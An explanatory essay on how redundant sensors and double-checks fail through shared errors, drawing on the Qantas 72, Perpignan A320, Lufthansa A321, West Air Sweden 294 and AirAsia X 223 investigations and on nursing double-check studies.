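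The ATSB thinks engineers would probably have found the flaw if they had systematically tried every type of input in each mode of the algorithm, and especially in the transitions between modes. It accepts that this is impractical for a whole flight-control system but considers it more justifiable for a small change like this one. It also says testers would not realistically have tried spikes 1.2 seconds apart unless somebody already suspected a problem. That is a fair defence of the testing but a weaker one of the design review, because a reviewer could have asked what would happen if a reading was wrong at the one moment when nothing checked it, without imagining this particular pattern.

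### What the investigation could not establish

Simulations strongly support the investigators' conclusion that the computers commanded both pitch-downs. They showed that the recorded elevator movements accounted for the aircraft's motion without any turbulence, and that the captain's stick movements could not have started the pitch-downs.

The spacing of the spikes is inferred, because unit 1 sent out the angle 16 times a second but the flight data recorder stored it only once a second, too seldom to show two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Airbus varied the length of the second spike in its simulation until the elevators moved as they had on the flight, and got a length of about 0.4 seconds. Reproducing the second pitch-down required a more complicated pattern of at least four spikes and two holds. A good match is weaker evidence when there are that many spikes to adjust, but the computers' fault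 messages also fit the explanation, and the maximum elevator movement in each pitch-down was close to what the active corrections could produce.

The cause of the spikes is much less certain. The ATSB concludes that the unit's processor module sometimes attached the value of one quantity to the label of another, so the unit sent out some other quantity's value as the angle of attack. The investigators could not identify the component responsible or the exact mechanism, but they found no fault in the vane. The unit marked most of its motion data as invalid but continued to mark its air data as valid.

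The investigators also couldn't find the trigger. They judged a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference all unlikely, including interference from a naval radio station near Learmonth. They could neither confirm nor rule out a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip, and testing the units for this at a suitable facility was not feasible.

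The unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006. It worked normally after a restart and passed a system test, so it stayed in service. A similar unit on another Qantas A330 failed in the same way in December 2008. The ATSB suspects a slight hardware weakness in a small number of units, although both failed units passed extensive testing afterwards.

### One case in 28 million flight hours

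Flight 72 is the only known case of this flaw affecting an aircraft's flight path in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. That is a rate of just under 4 per 100 million flight hours. The certification guidance allowed up to 10 per 100 million for a hazardous failure, so the aircraft met the standard.

The ATSB also thinks this failure could hardly have had worse consequences than it did. The elevator movement was close to the maximum that the two corrections could command. Near the ground, one correction would have been inactive, and the other would have required a false reading that lasted longer than the computers would allow. The design therefore made the loss of the aircraft very unlikely.

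The record is less reassuring about the algorithm itself. Airbus had set a stricter target of one in a billion hours, and the observed rate is about 36 times that. The true rate is very uncertain because the observed rate is based on a single event. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly one in a billion hours to one in 5 million, and the upper end would exceed the certification limit.

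Most of those 28 million hours did not test the flawed step, because it mattered only when a unit produced repeated spikes. That fault is known to have happened three times in over 128 million hours of unit operation across all aircraft types. In 2006 the aircraft flew on for half an hour with no effect on its path. In December 2008 the crew switched off the faulty air data after 28 seconds, using a procedure that Airbus had issued because of flight 72. Of the two flights on which the fault ran for more than 28 seconds, one ended in injuries. Like Ariane 4's successful launches, the long record mainly shows that the dangerous input was rare.

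The fault was also concentrated in one fleet. The A330s of Qantas and its subsidiary Jetstar flew about 313,000 hours from 2003 to 2008, with three units on each aircraft. Their three spike events amount to one per 313,000 unit hours, compared with one per 43 million or so overall. Choosing a fleet after seeing where the events occurred exaggerates the contrast, and the investigators found nothing unusual in how Qantas equipped or maintained its aircraft. Still, two of the three events came from a single unit, and the average for all units is a poor guide to the risk of flying with that one.

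The rarity of the failure supports the ATSB's finding that the aircraft met its safety standard, but not Airbus's assumption that the algorithm could cope with any fault in a single unit.

### The redesign

Airbus's first measure was a procedure for pilots. On 15 October 2008, eight days after the accident, it told crews of A330s with this make of unit to switch off both the air data and the motion data from any unit that reported a fault in its motion data. The European and Australian regulators later made the procedure mandatory.

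All of Qantas's A330s had new software by November 2009. According to ATSB (2011), the new algorithm still averages units 1 and 2 but has no 1.2-second hold. It also checks the consistency of the three values in additional ways and monitors each one for oscillation. If a unit's value oscillates, the algorithm ignores that unit for the rest of the flight, so a series of short spikes can now exclude a unit even if no single spike lasts a second. The manufacturer of the air data unit also agreed to improve the unit's self-test.

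The redesigned algorithm protects against false data from any one unit, but none of the actions the ATSB lists for it gives the monitor lane a different method of calculating the angle. The redesign also does not remove the danger of two units being wrong in the same way at once. Airbus had rated this extremely improbable, but frozen sensors caused it on an A320 near Perpignan the month after flight 72.

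## Two wrong sensors that outvoted the right one: the Airbus A320 at Perpignan, 2008

On 27 November 2008, seven weeks after flight 72, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan in southern France, killing all seven people on board. The pilots were slowing the aircraft to check its stall protection, unaware that ice had jammed two of its three angle-of-attack sensors at nearly the same value. The protection relied on those two sensors instead of the third, which still worked. The main account is *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010), the final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau. Albright (2016) reproduces the report's narrative and findings.

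A plain majority would have given the correct angle on flight 72. At Perpignan the majority was wrong.

### How two sensors froze at the same value

XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and had just had it repainted. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the fuselage. The maintenance manual requires them to tape over the gaps around each sensor first, but they left the sensors unprotected. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, high-pressure water got into at least two of the three sensors. Heaters keep ice off the vanes outside the fuselage, but nothing heats the inside of the sensor body.

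About 20 minutes after take-off, at 32,000 feet, the water froze on the bearings. Sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, and stayed there for the rest of the flight. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011) describes a later test by the BEA's investigators, which showed that a small quantity of water, once frozen, was enough to block a sensor.

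The two values matched closely largely because the aircraft was cruising steadily when the vanes stuck, so both were correctly showing nearly the same angle. The vanes sit on opposite sides of the fuselage, which helps if a bird hits one of them, but the rinse reached both.

### The vote

The *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, explains how the A321, a longer version of the A320, handles the three readings. The computers that control the elevators and ailerons continually compare each reading with the mean of all three. If a reading is too far from the mean, they reject the unit that supplied it. As long as units 1 and 2 both pass, the computers use only those two in their calculations, and unit 3 serves as a check.

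The table applies that comparison to the last 35 seconds before the stall warning at Perpignan. The speeds and the frozen values come from the flight recorder. The last value for sensor 3 is an estimate from the aircraft's recorded pitch and descent, and its earlier values are illustrative. The table omits the real system's corrections for the fuselage and flaps.

| Speed (knots) | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Mean | Sensor 2's distance from mean | Sensor 3's distance from mean |
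|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136 | 4.2° | 3.8° | 5° | 4.3° | 0.5° | 0.7° |
| 123.5 | 4.2° | 3.8° | 9° | 5.7° | 1.9° | 3.3° |
| 107 | 4.2° | 3.8° | 15° | 7.7° | 3.9° | 7.3° |
| 99 | 4.2° | 3.8° | 20° | 9.3° | 5.5° | 10.7° |

With a threshold of 3 degrees, for example, the computers would reject unit 3 by the time the aircraft had slowed to 123.5 knots. A different threshold would only change when unit 3 is rejected, because the one correct reading is always the furthest from the mean. After the rejection, the remaining two readings differ by 0.4 degrees and appear valid.

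Rejecting unit 3 removed the last comparison that could have shown something was wrong, but it didn't itself disable the stall protection, which was already using only units 1 and 2. With those two readings stuck at about 4 degrees, the protection would not activate however slowly the aircraft flew. The computers didn't apply full thrust or limit how far the captain could raise the nose.

No simple rule for combining three readings works in every case. If the computers had acted on the highest of the three, they would have protected the A320 at Perpignan, but under the same rule they would have pushed flight 72's nose down in response to a single false spike.

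### Why the stall warning still sounded

The stall warning sounded at 99 knots, at about the correct angle of attack with the flaps set for landing. David and Sartorius take this as evidence that sensor 3 was working at that moment, since the other two were still reading about 4 degrees. The warning evidently did not need two sensors to agree.

If any one sensor can trigger the warning, a missed stall is less likely but false alarms are more likely. Satcom Guru (2019), an engineering blog, describes the same trade-off on the Boeing 737, where either side's sensor can trigger the warning. One failure disables only half of the system, but a single bad sensor can set off a false warning. According to preliminary information in BEA's *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by British Airways*, the failure of one air data unit triggered a stall warning as the aircraft approached London Heathrow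 on 6 July 2026. A second warning followed at 3,000 feet, with a "possible aggressive recovery", before the aircraft landed safely.

A warning can reasonably rest on weaker evidence than an automatic command, because the pilots can check other instruments before they act. ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* notes that in the A330 software revised after flight 72, a unit no longer causes spurious stall warnings once the computers have rejected it over its angle of attack. That change would have spared flight 72's crew much confusion, but at Perpignan the same rule could have silenced the only correct warning.

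### What the crew did, and what they could see

The crew was checking whether the stall protection worked. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Airbus's manual for customer acceptance flights requires the crew to anticipate that the system may not work and to decide beforehand how to stop the check. A test engineer first briefs the pilots on the minimum speeds for the aircraft's weight and flap setting. Those speeds don't depend on the angle-of-attack sensors, so they can expose a fault in the sensors.

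The two XL Airways pilots had no training for such flights, and the Air New Zealand captain helping them had never performed one. An air traffic controller refused some of the manoeuvres they wanted, so they fitted the checks in where they could. During the approach to Perpignan, the XL captain talked of postponing or skipping the low-speed check, then began it at about 4,000 feet without anyone reading out the minimum speeds. Airbus's manual puts the check at 14,000 feet, as the Air New Zealand captain had said earlier in the flight.

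The aircraft slowed through 107 knots, its minimum speed, seven seconds before the stall warning. If the pilots had agreed to end the test at that speed, they would have found the fault before the stall. They waited for the protection to act, so their safety depended on the equipment they were testing.

They were also in a poor position to recover. As the aircraft slowed, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable tail surface, all the way to its nose-up stop. Working stall protection would have halted the trim, so the frozen sensors contributed to this too. When the warning sounded, the captain applied full thrust and lowered the nose, the standard technique. The nose came down, but the control system soon switched to direct law, in which pilots have to trim by hand. The displays showed a message to do so, but nobody moved the trim wheel.

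Full thrust and the stabiliser's position raised the nose again, and the captain could not hold it down even with his stick fully forward. The nose reached 57 degrees above the horizon and the speed fell below 40 knots. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

The BEA attributed the loss of control to both the improvised demonstration and the blocked sensors, which seems fair. Airliners rarely fly slowly enough to need stall protection, so the frozen sensors might have gone unnoticed on an ordinary flight. If the crew had done the demonstration at 14,000 feet, they would have had far more height to recover.

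Still, the pilots had very little warning. No alert indicated that the sensors had stuck, and the limits on their speed displays were misleading. The computers derive those limits partly from the measured angle of attack. With that angle frozen, the displayed limits fell in proportion to the aircraft's speed, so the pilots could not reach the limit they were waiting for by slowing down. For example, a limit at 80 percent of the current speed would have been 109 knots when the aircraft was flying at 136 knots, and 79 knots when it was flying at 99 knots.

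The one indirect sign of the error was a "CHECK GW" (gross weight) message on a cockpit screen. The aircraft estimates its weight from the angle of attack, and separately from its take-off weight and the fuel it has burned. The message appeared because the two estimates had drifted apart. According to the findings that Albright reproduces, the crew didn't notice it. The comparison had detected the error using independent evidence, but the message didn't mention the sensors.

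### The same error near Pamplona, with the opposite effect

Six years later, two sensors froze on a Lufthansa A321 and triggered a protection the aircraft didn't need. The flight left Bilbao, Spain, on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. According to the BFU, sensors 1 and 2 stuck at around 4.5 degrees about eight minutes after take-off, while the aircraft was climbing.

Stall protection compares the angle of attack with a limit that falls as the aircraft gets closer to the speed of sound. When the A321 had accelerated to Mach 0.675 (67.5 percent of the speed of sound), the limit was 4.2 degrees. The frozen reading was 0.3 degrees higher, so the computers calculated that the aircraft was over the limit. The co-pilot, who had noticed something odd on his speed display, disconnected the autopilot. The protection became active at once and pushed the nose down.

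He pulled his stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, after losing about 4,000 feet. He then had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level.

About a minute after the nose dropped, the computers rejected unit 3, the only one with a correct reading. A maintenance message on board also listed sensor 3 as faulty. Lufthansa's technicians suggested by text message that the crew could switch unit 3 off. The crew did so, but nothing changed, and they switched it back on. The technicians then looked at all three readings and realised that sensors 1 and 2 might be the frozen ones. At 08:59, 55 minutes after the upset began, the crew switched off unit 2.

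With unit 3 rejected and unit 2 off, the computers had only unit 1, which is not enough for normal law. They switched to alternate law, a mode with fewer protections. Unit 1 was still frozen, but the computers no longer used its reading to push the nose down. The aircraft landed safely about 50 minutes later.

At Perpignan, a frozen reading of about 4 degrees was far too low for a slow aircraft, so the protection never came on. Near Pamplona, almost the same reading was slightly too high for a fast aircraft, and the protection came on when the crew didn't want it. A shared error can keep a protection from activating or trigger it, depending on what the aircraft is doing. Making the protection easier or harder to activate would reduce one danger and increase the other.

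Airbus sent operators a new procedure on 8 December 2014. The next day the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made it mandatory through emergency directive 2014-0266-E and issued a similar directive for the A330 and A340. Under the procedure, crews with this problem switch off two of the three air data units, which forces the aircraft into alternate law. They don't have to work out which sensors are wrong, but they lose the full stall protection for the rest of the flight. According to the notice to operators, in some cases even holding the stick fully back might not stop the nose from dropping, so crews need to act quickly.

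The hazard wasn't entirely new. A pilots' forum thread, *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes* (2012), quotes an A320 bulletin with a similar instruction almost two years earlier. The bulletin may have covered only certain sensors, since the Lufthansa crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook.

### Detecting a reading that doesn't change

A stuck sensor can be detected because its reading stays constant when it should change. At Perpignan, the readings from sensors 1 and 2 did not change for 40 minutes, while the aircraft climbed to 39,000 feet, descended almost to sea level and slowed from about 300 knots to 99. For a program that checked each sensor's history, this would have been ample reason to reject both, even though they agreed.

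The US Department of Transportation later published a rule requiring similar new software across the A320 family, with monitoring designed to detect blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. The rule's stated purpose is to prevent unwanted nose-down commands like the one near Pamplona.

Such a monitor must allow for healthy vanes, which also move very little in a steady climb or cruise. If it rejects a vane too soon, the aircraft loses a good sensor, but if it waits for a clear change in speed, the protection may already have come on. On the Lufthansa flight, the upset came only about seven minutes after the vanes froze. The monitor would also miss a vane that moves freely but reads several degrees wrong. And if it rejects two vanes, the computers have nothing to compare the third with, so the aircraft still loses its full protection, though the crew would at least know about the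 loss.

### Different types of sensor

All three sensors on the Lufthansa aircraft were the same model from the same manufacturer. The BFU watched the manufacturer examine them and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. If the cause of two failures is unknown, it is hard to be confident that a third sensor of the same model won't fail too.

Replacing one of the three sensors with a different type would do little under the existing vote. The two matching sensors could still freeze together and outvote the third, as two frozen sensors outvoted a working one at Perpignan. Mixing types helps if all three differ, or if the computers count two sensors of the same type as one vote. The types must also differ in the weakness that causes the failure. Three different vanes would have been no safer from that rinse if their bodies all let in water.

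### A calculated angle of attack

Computers can also estimate the angle of attack without a vane. In still air with the wings level, the angle of attack is roughly the nose's angle above the horizon minus the angle of climb. When the stall warning sounded at Perpignan, the nose was 18.6 degrees above the horizon and the aircraft was descending at about 1.4 degrees, which gives an angle of attack of about 20 degrees. The frozen sensors were showing 4 degrees, an error large enough that even this rough calculation would have exposed it.

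This check would have been much less useful near Pamplona. The nose was 4.5 degrees up and the climb rate implies a flight path of about 1 degree, so the true angle was around 3.5 degrees, only a degree below the frozen reading. Rising or sinking air can easily cause a difference that large, because the simple calculation ignores vertical wind. A 10-knot vertical wind changes the true angle by about 1.4 degrees at 400 knots and by nearly 6 degrees at 100 knots. A comparator tolerant enough to ignore gusts would probably not have caught the Lufthansa error before the nose dropped.

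A calculated value must also use data from equipment that does not share the fault. Water in a vane has no effect on the gyroscopes that measure pitch. On flight 72, however, a single box supplied both the false angle of attack and faulty motion data, so a calculation based on that box would have been suspect too.

### The enhanced system for the Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known plan to add a calculated value is for the Boeing 737 MAX, which has only two vanes. In both of its fatal accidents, in 2018 and 2019, one vane sent false readings to the flight controls; 346 people died. A US law now requires a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" (Federal Register, 2025) or an equivalent. Aviation Week's *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits* reports that EASA also required the system when it approved the aircraft's return to service, and describes it as a third source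 of data.

The US Federal Aviation Administration approved the system when it certified the 737 MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft, on 20 October 2026. KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that Boeing expects to begin deliveries in 2027. According to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, the resulting deadlines for the rest of the family are October 2027 for newly certificated aircraft and October 2029 for those already in service. The retrofit is large, since Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 MAX aircraft by the end of September 2026, according to The Tribune's *Boeings 737-10 receives FAA certification, deliveries expected to begin in coming months*.

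Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that check whether each vane behaves as expected. This is more limited than what the words "synthetic" and "third source" suggest, which is a separately calculated angle that could settle a dispute between the two vanes. At take-off, a vane should briefly swing to a high angle, then settle near zero once the aircraft has enough speed. A vane that jumps to a very high angle and loses its heating current has probably hit a bird. When a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots see an alert naming the left or right vane. They also get a switch to turn off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall.

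Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and say the monitors would have caught every sensor failure they found. This is encouraging, but Boeing ran the test itself, and the test covers only failures the engineers could recognise in the records. Boeing gives no figure for how often the monitors would wrongly reject a healthy vane.

Unlike a comparator, the monitors can reject both vanes when they agree, because each check judges a vane by its own behaviour. Perpignan would still be a hard case for the three checks Boeing describes, because both vanes presumably worked normally during take-off, then stuck at a believable angle in cruise without hitting anything.

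## The crew as the deciding channel: West Air Sweden 294 and AirAsia X 223

On flight 72 and at Perpignan, computers decided which sensors to trust. When two cockpit displays disagree, the pilots usually decide which one to trust, and they can check a third instrument to find out which is wrong. Unlike a voting program, they can use any available evidence, including the view from the window. But this takes time, and they can make the same mistake as the machine they are checking.

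In January 2016, one of the attitude displays on West Air Sweden flight 294 failed. A comparator detected the mismatch, but the pilots did not establish which display was wrong before the aircraft was almost beyond recovery. On AirAsia X flight 223, in March 2015, the captain typed a wrong longitude. All three inertial units used it to set their starting position, so they agreed on a position 11,000 kilometres from the aircraft.

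### A false climb in the dark

West Air Sweden 294 was a mail flight from Oslo to Tromsø with two pilots on board. On 8 January 2016, it crashed in the mountains of northern Sweden 80 seconds after the captain's display began to show the nose rising. Both pilots died. The main account is the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *Accident in Oajevágge, Norrbotten County, Sweden on 8 January 2016* (2016).

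The aircraft, a Bombardier CRJ200, had three sources of attitude data. Inertial unit 1 supplied the captain's display on the left, inertial unit 2 supplied the co-pilot's on the right, and a standby instrument worked independently of both. There was no moon, and the pilots had probably lit the cockpit to read their charts, so they could see almost nothing outside.

A comparator checked the two main displays against each other. If their pitch readings differed by more than 4 degrees, the letters PIT began to flash in a yellow box on both displays after 0.7 seconds. At least a second later, a caution message appeared on a central screen with a single chime.

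While the aircraft was flying level at 33,000 feet, unit 1 began to send a false pitch angle that rose by about 6 degrees per second. The unit's self-test still marked the data as valid. If the test had caught the fault, a red failure flag would have replaced the attitude on the captain's display.

The displays also had a declutter function that removed secondary information at extreme attitudes so the pilots could concentrate on recovering. It came on when the displayed pitch passed 30 degrees nose-up or 20 degrees nose-down, or when the displayed roll passed 65 degrees. Red chevrons then appeared, pointing in the direction of recovery, and the PIT warning disappeared. Because declutter responded to the displayed attitude and not the true one, a large enough display error triggered it and removed the warning about that error.

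The flight recorder stored only unit 1's attitude, so the investigators took the captain's display from the recording and reconstructed the co-pilot's by simulation.

| Time from start of fault | Captain's display | Co-pilot's display | PIT warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | about 15° nose-up | level flight | flashing on both displays |
| 4 to 5 s | 30° nose-up, chevrons pointing down | still near level flight | gone from the captain's display |
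| 13 s | chevrons pointing down | 20° nose-down, chevrons pointing up | gone from both displays |

### Three and a half seconds of warning

How long the warning stayed on the faulty display depended on how fast the error grew. In level flight, the comparator detected the mismatch when the false pitch reached about 5 degrees, and declutter removed the warning at 30. If the false pitch rises at *r* degrees per second, the warning is therefore visible for roughly

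25/*r* − 0.7 seconds

At 6 degrees per second, that is about 3.5 seconds, and a faster-growing error would leave the crew even less time to see the warning. The investigators estimate that the PIT warning flashed at most four times on the captain's display.

The autopilot disconnected about three seconds after the fault began, probably because its two computers were sending different pitch commands. The disconnection set off a continuous alarm, and the caution chime sounded while the alarm was still going. Neither pilot commented on the alarm or the chime.

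The elevators moved nose-down at about the third or fourth second, as the chevrons appeared or slightly before. The investigators think the captain was responding to his display, as he was trained to do when he couldn't see outside. Until then the aircraft had stayed level without the autopilot, so he could safely have waited a little and compared the instruments. But a pilot who believes the nose is rising through 30 degrees has good reason to act at once.

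The captain's response made it harder to compare the instruments. The vertical acceleration fell to about −1 g, which probably lifted both pilots against their belts, and loose manuals seem to have hit the cockpit ceiling. The negative g also triggered the engines' oil-pressure warning. As the nose dropped, the co-pilot's display also passed its declutter limit, which removed the last PIT warning. The co-pilot had presumably had that warning in front of him for more than ten seconds, far longer than the captain, but the captain was flying.

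Throughout, the pilots had evidence in view that could have shown which display was wrong. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority assumes that the standby instrument was working, although its readings weren't recorded. Neither pilot mentioned it. Each pilot could also see the other's display without turning his head. The captain's own display contained a clue too. When it showed the nose 15 degrees up, the altitude and airspeed hadn't changed, as they soon would have in a real climb that steep.

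The co-pilot's first instruction, "Come up", came about 13 seconds after the fault began. Four seconds later the aircraft exceeded its maximum operating speed. The investigators rate the chances of recovery beyond 23 seconds into the fault as small. For the rest of the flight, the pilots mostly disagreed about which way to turn.

### What the design expected of the pilots

The aircraft's safety depended on the pilots working out which display was wrong. Bombardier expected each inertial unit to have fewer than 5.7 undetected failures per million flight hours. If every such failure would destroy the aircraft unless the crew resolved it, and the target were one catastrophe per billion hours, the pilots could fail to resolve only about 1 in 5,700. This limit is too strict, since many undetected failures are presumably slower or milder, and the investigators found no earlier failure like this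 one. Still, it shows how heavily a design can rely on people without anyone having measured whether they can do the task.

Both pilots had practised the procedure for mismatched displays, but their airline's simulator did not reproduce this failure accurately. Its programmed fault drifted by 8 degrees per minute, 45 times slower than the real one. At that rate, a crew has just over three minutes between the warning and declutter. The simulator also kept the PIT warning on the display after declutter, whereas the real aircraft removed it, and the investigators found no manual that mentioned the removal. They suggest that pilots trained this way might trust a faulty decluttered display. With no warning showing, the pilots would have reason to think that the two displays agreed.

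The investigators recommended keeping such warnings visible at extreme attitudes and adopting a standard set of spoken calls for unexpected situations. A pilot who sees the pitch rising would say "Nose high", and the other would confirm it from his own display. If he couldn't, they would compare attitudes. This exchange checks one display against the other, as a comparator does, but it also directs both pilots to the same question.

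The report emphasizes communication most, and formally attributes the accident to "insufficient operational prerequisites" for managing a failure in a redundant system. Spoken calls would probably have been too slow to prevent the first push on the controls, but they might have ended it within a few seconds. Keeping the warning visible would also help, though it wouldn't show which display was wrong. If the comparator had read the standby instrument as well as the two main displays, a two-out-of-three vote could have identified unit 1 as faulty almost immediately, without relying on the startled pilots.

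Once the crew had identified the fault, one switch would have put unit 2's attitude on both displays, leaving the standby instrument as the only check on them.

### One longitude for three inertial units

AirAsia X 223, an Airbus A330, left Sydney for Kuala Lumpur on 10 March 2015 with 212 passengers and 10 crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Data entry and navigational issues involving Airbus A330-343X 9M-XXM* (2016) traces the flight's navigation problems to a missing digit.

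An inertial unit works out its position by adding the movement it measures to a known starting point. Before departure, the captain read that point from a sign at the gate and typed it into the flight management system.

| | Longitude in the system's format | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15109.8 E | 151° 9.8′ east, Sydney Airport |
| Entered | 01519.8 E | 15° 19.8′ east, near Cape Town |

He left out the zero, which moved the starting point by almost 136 degrees of longitude, or more than 11,000 kilometres.

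All three of the aircraft's inertial units started from the typed longitude. Their agreement was good evidence that no gyroscope or accelerometer had failed, but no evidence that the starting point was right, because three working units will agree as closely on Cape Town as on Sydney. One pre-flight check required each unit's position to be within 5 nautical miles of the flight management system's. The units probably passed, because all of these positions contained the same error.

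The units could check part of what the captain had typed. The Earth's rotation affects their gyroscopes differently at different latitudes, so they can estimate their latitude. The effect is the same at every longitude, so they could check the longitude only against the position stored from the previous flight. The ATSB thinks they probably detected the discrepancy, and that a prompt to realign them appeared.

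The wrong position also produced a wrong heading. The units measure direction from true north, and the system converts this to a magnetic heading using the local magnetic variation, the angle between true and magnetic north. The variation was 12.56 degrees east at Sydney and 23.57 degrees west at the false position, a difference of about 36 degrees. During the take-off run, the main displays showed a heading of 193 degrees on a runway that pointed to 155 degrees. The standby compass was unaffected because it senses the Earth's magnetic field directly.

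### The satellite position that the system discarded

The aircraft's two satellite receivers provided an independent position, which differed from that of the inertial units by thousands of kilometres. On this A330, however, satellite data reached the flight management system only through the inertial units. If the satellite and inertial positions differed greatly, the system discarded the satellite position and used the inertial units alone.

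That rule makes sense if a receiver fails, but it depends on the inertial position being accurate. As at Perpignan, the system rejected the correct source. Another safeguard also failed. The system normally resets its position to the known coordinates of the runway when the pilots apply take-off thrust without a valid satellite position, but according to Airbus, the error was too large for it to correct in the time available.

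The system took time to discard the satellite data. Before the aircraft left the gate, a page on the control unit showed "GPS PRIMARY" and an accuracy of "HIGH", which both pilots wrongly took as confirmation that they had set up the navigation correctly. By the time the satellite checks failed, the aircraft was taxiing, when pilots don't normally look at that page.

Several other checks compared one product of the system with another, or with a document that didn't depend on the aircraft's position.

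| Check before take-off | Could it reveal the error? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the entered data | Yes | The first officer missed the wrong longitude |
| Route distance and fuel against the paper flight plan | No, because neither depended on the aircraft's position | The figures matched |
| Inertial positions against the flight management system | No, because they shared the typed longitude | They probably matched |
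| Main headings against the standby compass | Yes | The pilots did not notice the difference |
| Aircraft's place on the map display | Yes | The pilots omitted the check or used an unsuitable display setting |

### How the crew explained the alerts

The captain could not remember whether he had aligned the units twice, but he believed that some of the airline's A330s needed this. A second prompt would therefore have looked normal to him, especially since it closely resembled the first. The first officer saw something flash on the captain's navigation display, too briefly to read. He didn't mention it because no message had appeared on the central monitoring screen, which Airbus crews rely on for identifying faults and finding the remedies.

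The pilots heard a chime around engine start and two more as they waited to take off. Each time they found no message and carried on. The aircraft's fault report shows that the satellite checks had failed 14 and 9 minutes before take-off, and each failure should have produced a chime and a message. The ATSB thinks a message probably did appear and the crew did not recall it.

As the aircraft lifted off, an automatic voice warned of terrain. The captain could see that nothing was in the way and told the first officer to ignore the warning. He was right about the terrain, but the false alert was also a sign that the aircraft's computers had the wrong position. The crew had a plausible reason to dismiss each of these signs separately, and nobody connected them. Their shared confidence in the navigation was unfounded, because the displays and both pilots all relied on the longitude that one pilot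 had typed.

The autopilot then turned the aircraft left onto an actual magnetic heading of 132 degrees, while the displays showed 170. This took it into the departure path of the parallel runway, where another aircraft was lined up. An air traffic controller noticed the turn on radar and held the other aircraft on the ground. When the crew later reported a displayed heading of 220 degrees, the controller asked for the standby compass reading, which was 180 and matched the radar. The controller settled the question from outside the cockpit, using radar and the standby compass, neither of which relied on the typed longitude.

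The pilots had no checklist for this situation and misdiagnosed it. The first officer had recently practised for blocked airspeed sensors, so he suspected the air data. He switched off inertial units 1 and 3, intending to reset them, before the captain had clearly confirmed the action. Both units were working normally. This disconnected the autopilot, removed most of the captain's flight information and put the aircraft into alternate law. Unit 2 still had the wrong heading because it had started from the same longitude. By then cloud had closed in at Sydney, so the crew flew to Melbourne by hand under radar guidance and landed safely.

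On West Air Sweden 294, the comparator detected the disagreement, but the pilots failed to resolve it. More time to compare the displays would have helped them. On AirAsia X 223, the units whose agreement should have protected the flight shared the captain's error, and the system discarded the satellite position that contradicted them. The pilots had plenty of time at Sydney, but most of what they compared came from the same mistaken entry.

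### When a second person is an independent check

The first officer's review of the captain's entries was meant to be a second channel. Normally he would have set up the cockpit himself while the captain inspected the outside of the aircraft, but the captain had asked him to swap tasks. He returned to find most of the work done and checked what was already on the screen. He rarely found errors in such checks, and the ATSB thinks expecting to find none probably contributed to his missing the wrong longitude.

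Hospitals have studied the same arrangement more closely, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. In an independent double-check, the second nurse works out the answer without knowing the first nurse's answer, while in a "primed" check, the second nurse knows that answer and confirms it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, points out that a signature showing that two nurses checked a dose doesn't establish that they checked it independently.

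For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues directly observed 298 nurses on children's wards giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients, rather than relying on signatures or the nurses' own reports. The nurses nearly always double-checked when the rules required it, but the two checks were rarely independent. Primed (non-independent) double-checks reduced neither the number nor the severity of errors compared with a check by one nurse. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes.

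This is strong evidence that a required second check often isn't a second channel, but weaker evidence about what such checks achieve. Nurses seldom skipped a required check, so the single-checked doses of those medicines must have been a small group, perhaps given in unusual circumstances. Independent checks were also too rare for the study to show whether they work.

When nurses did a second check that the rules did not require, errors on those doses were less likely and less serious, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study. A nurse who asks a colleague for help may be unsure about the dose, so the colleague may look harder for a mistake. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful to begin with, which an observational study cannot easily rule out.

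*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one checker and 2.12 with two. This suggests that the second nurse caught about 29 percent of the errors the first had missed. An independent checker who caught 90 percent would have reduced the rate to about 0.3 per 1,000. The second nurse may have caught fewer because of diffused responsibility, in which each nurse relies on the other to find mistakes.

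The wider evidence doesn't show how much a second check helps. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. An expert quoted in Australian Pharmacist's *Double-checking does not always reduce medication errors* advises pharmacists to keep doing independent double-checks until better evidence is available. That seems sensible, because most of the studies in the review had not established whether the checks were independent.

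Cockpit checks have similar weaknesses. On AirAsia X 223, one pilot read out a heading, then both looked at the instruments and said "Check" without saying what they read. The ATSB thinks the pilots would have been more likely to notice the difference if they had read the headings aloud. To check the longitude, the first officer could have read the gate sign himself and called out the number before looking at the screen.

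Ordinary checks probably catch most typing mistakes. The ATSB cites a 3 percent error rate for people keying a seven-digit phone number, yet Airbus had received only 13 reports since January 2010 of wrong starting positions causing trouble in flight. But two pilots who read the same incorrect sign will both be wrong, and several AI reviewers can all be wrong in the same way if they work from the same faulty evidence.

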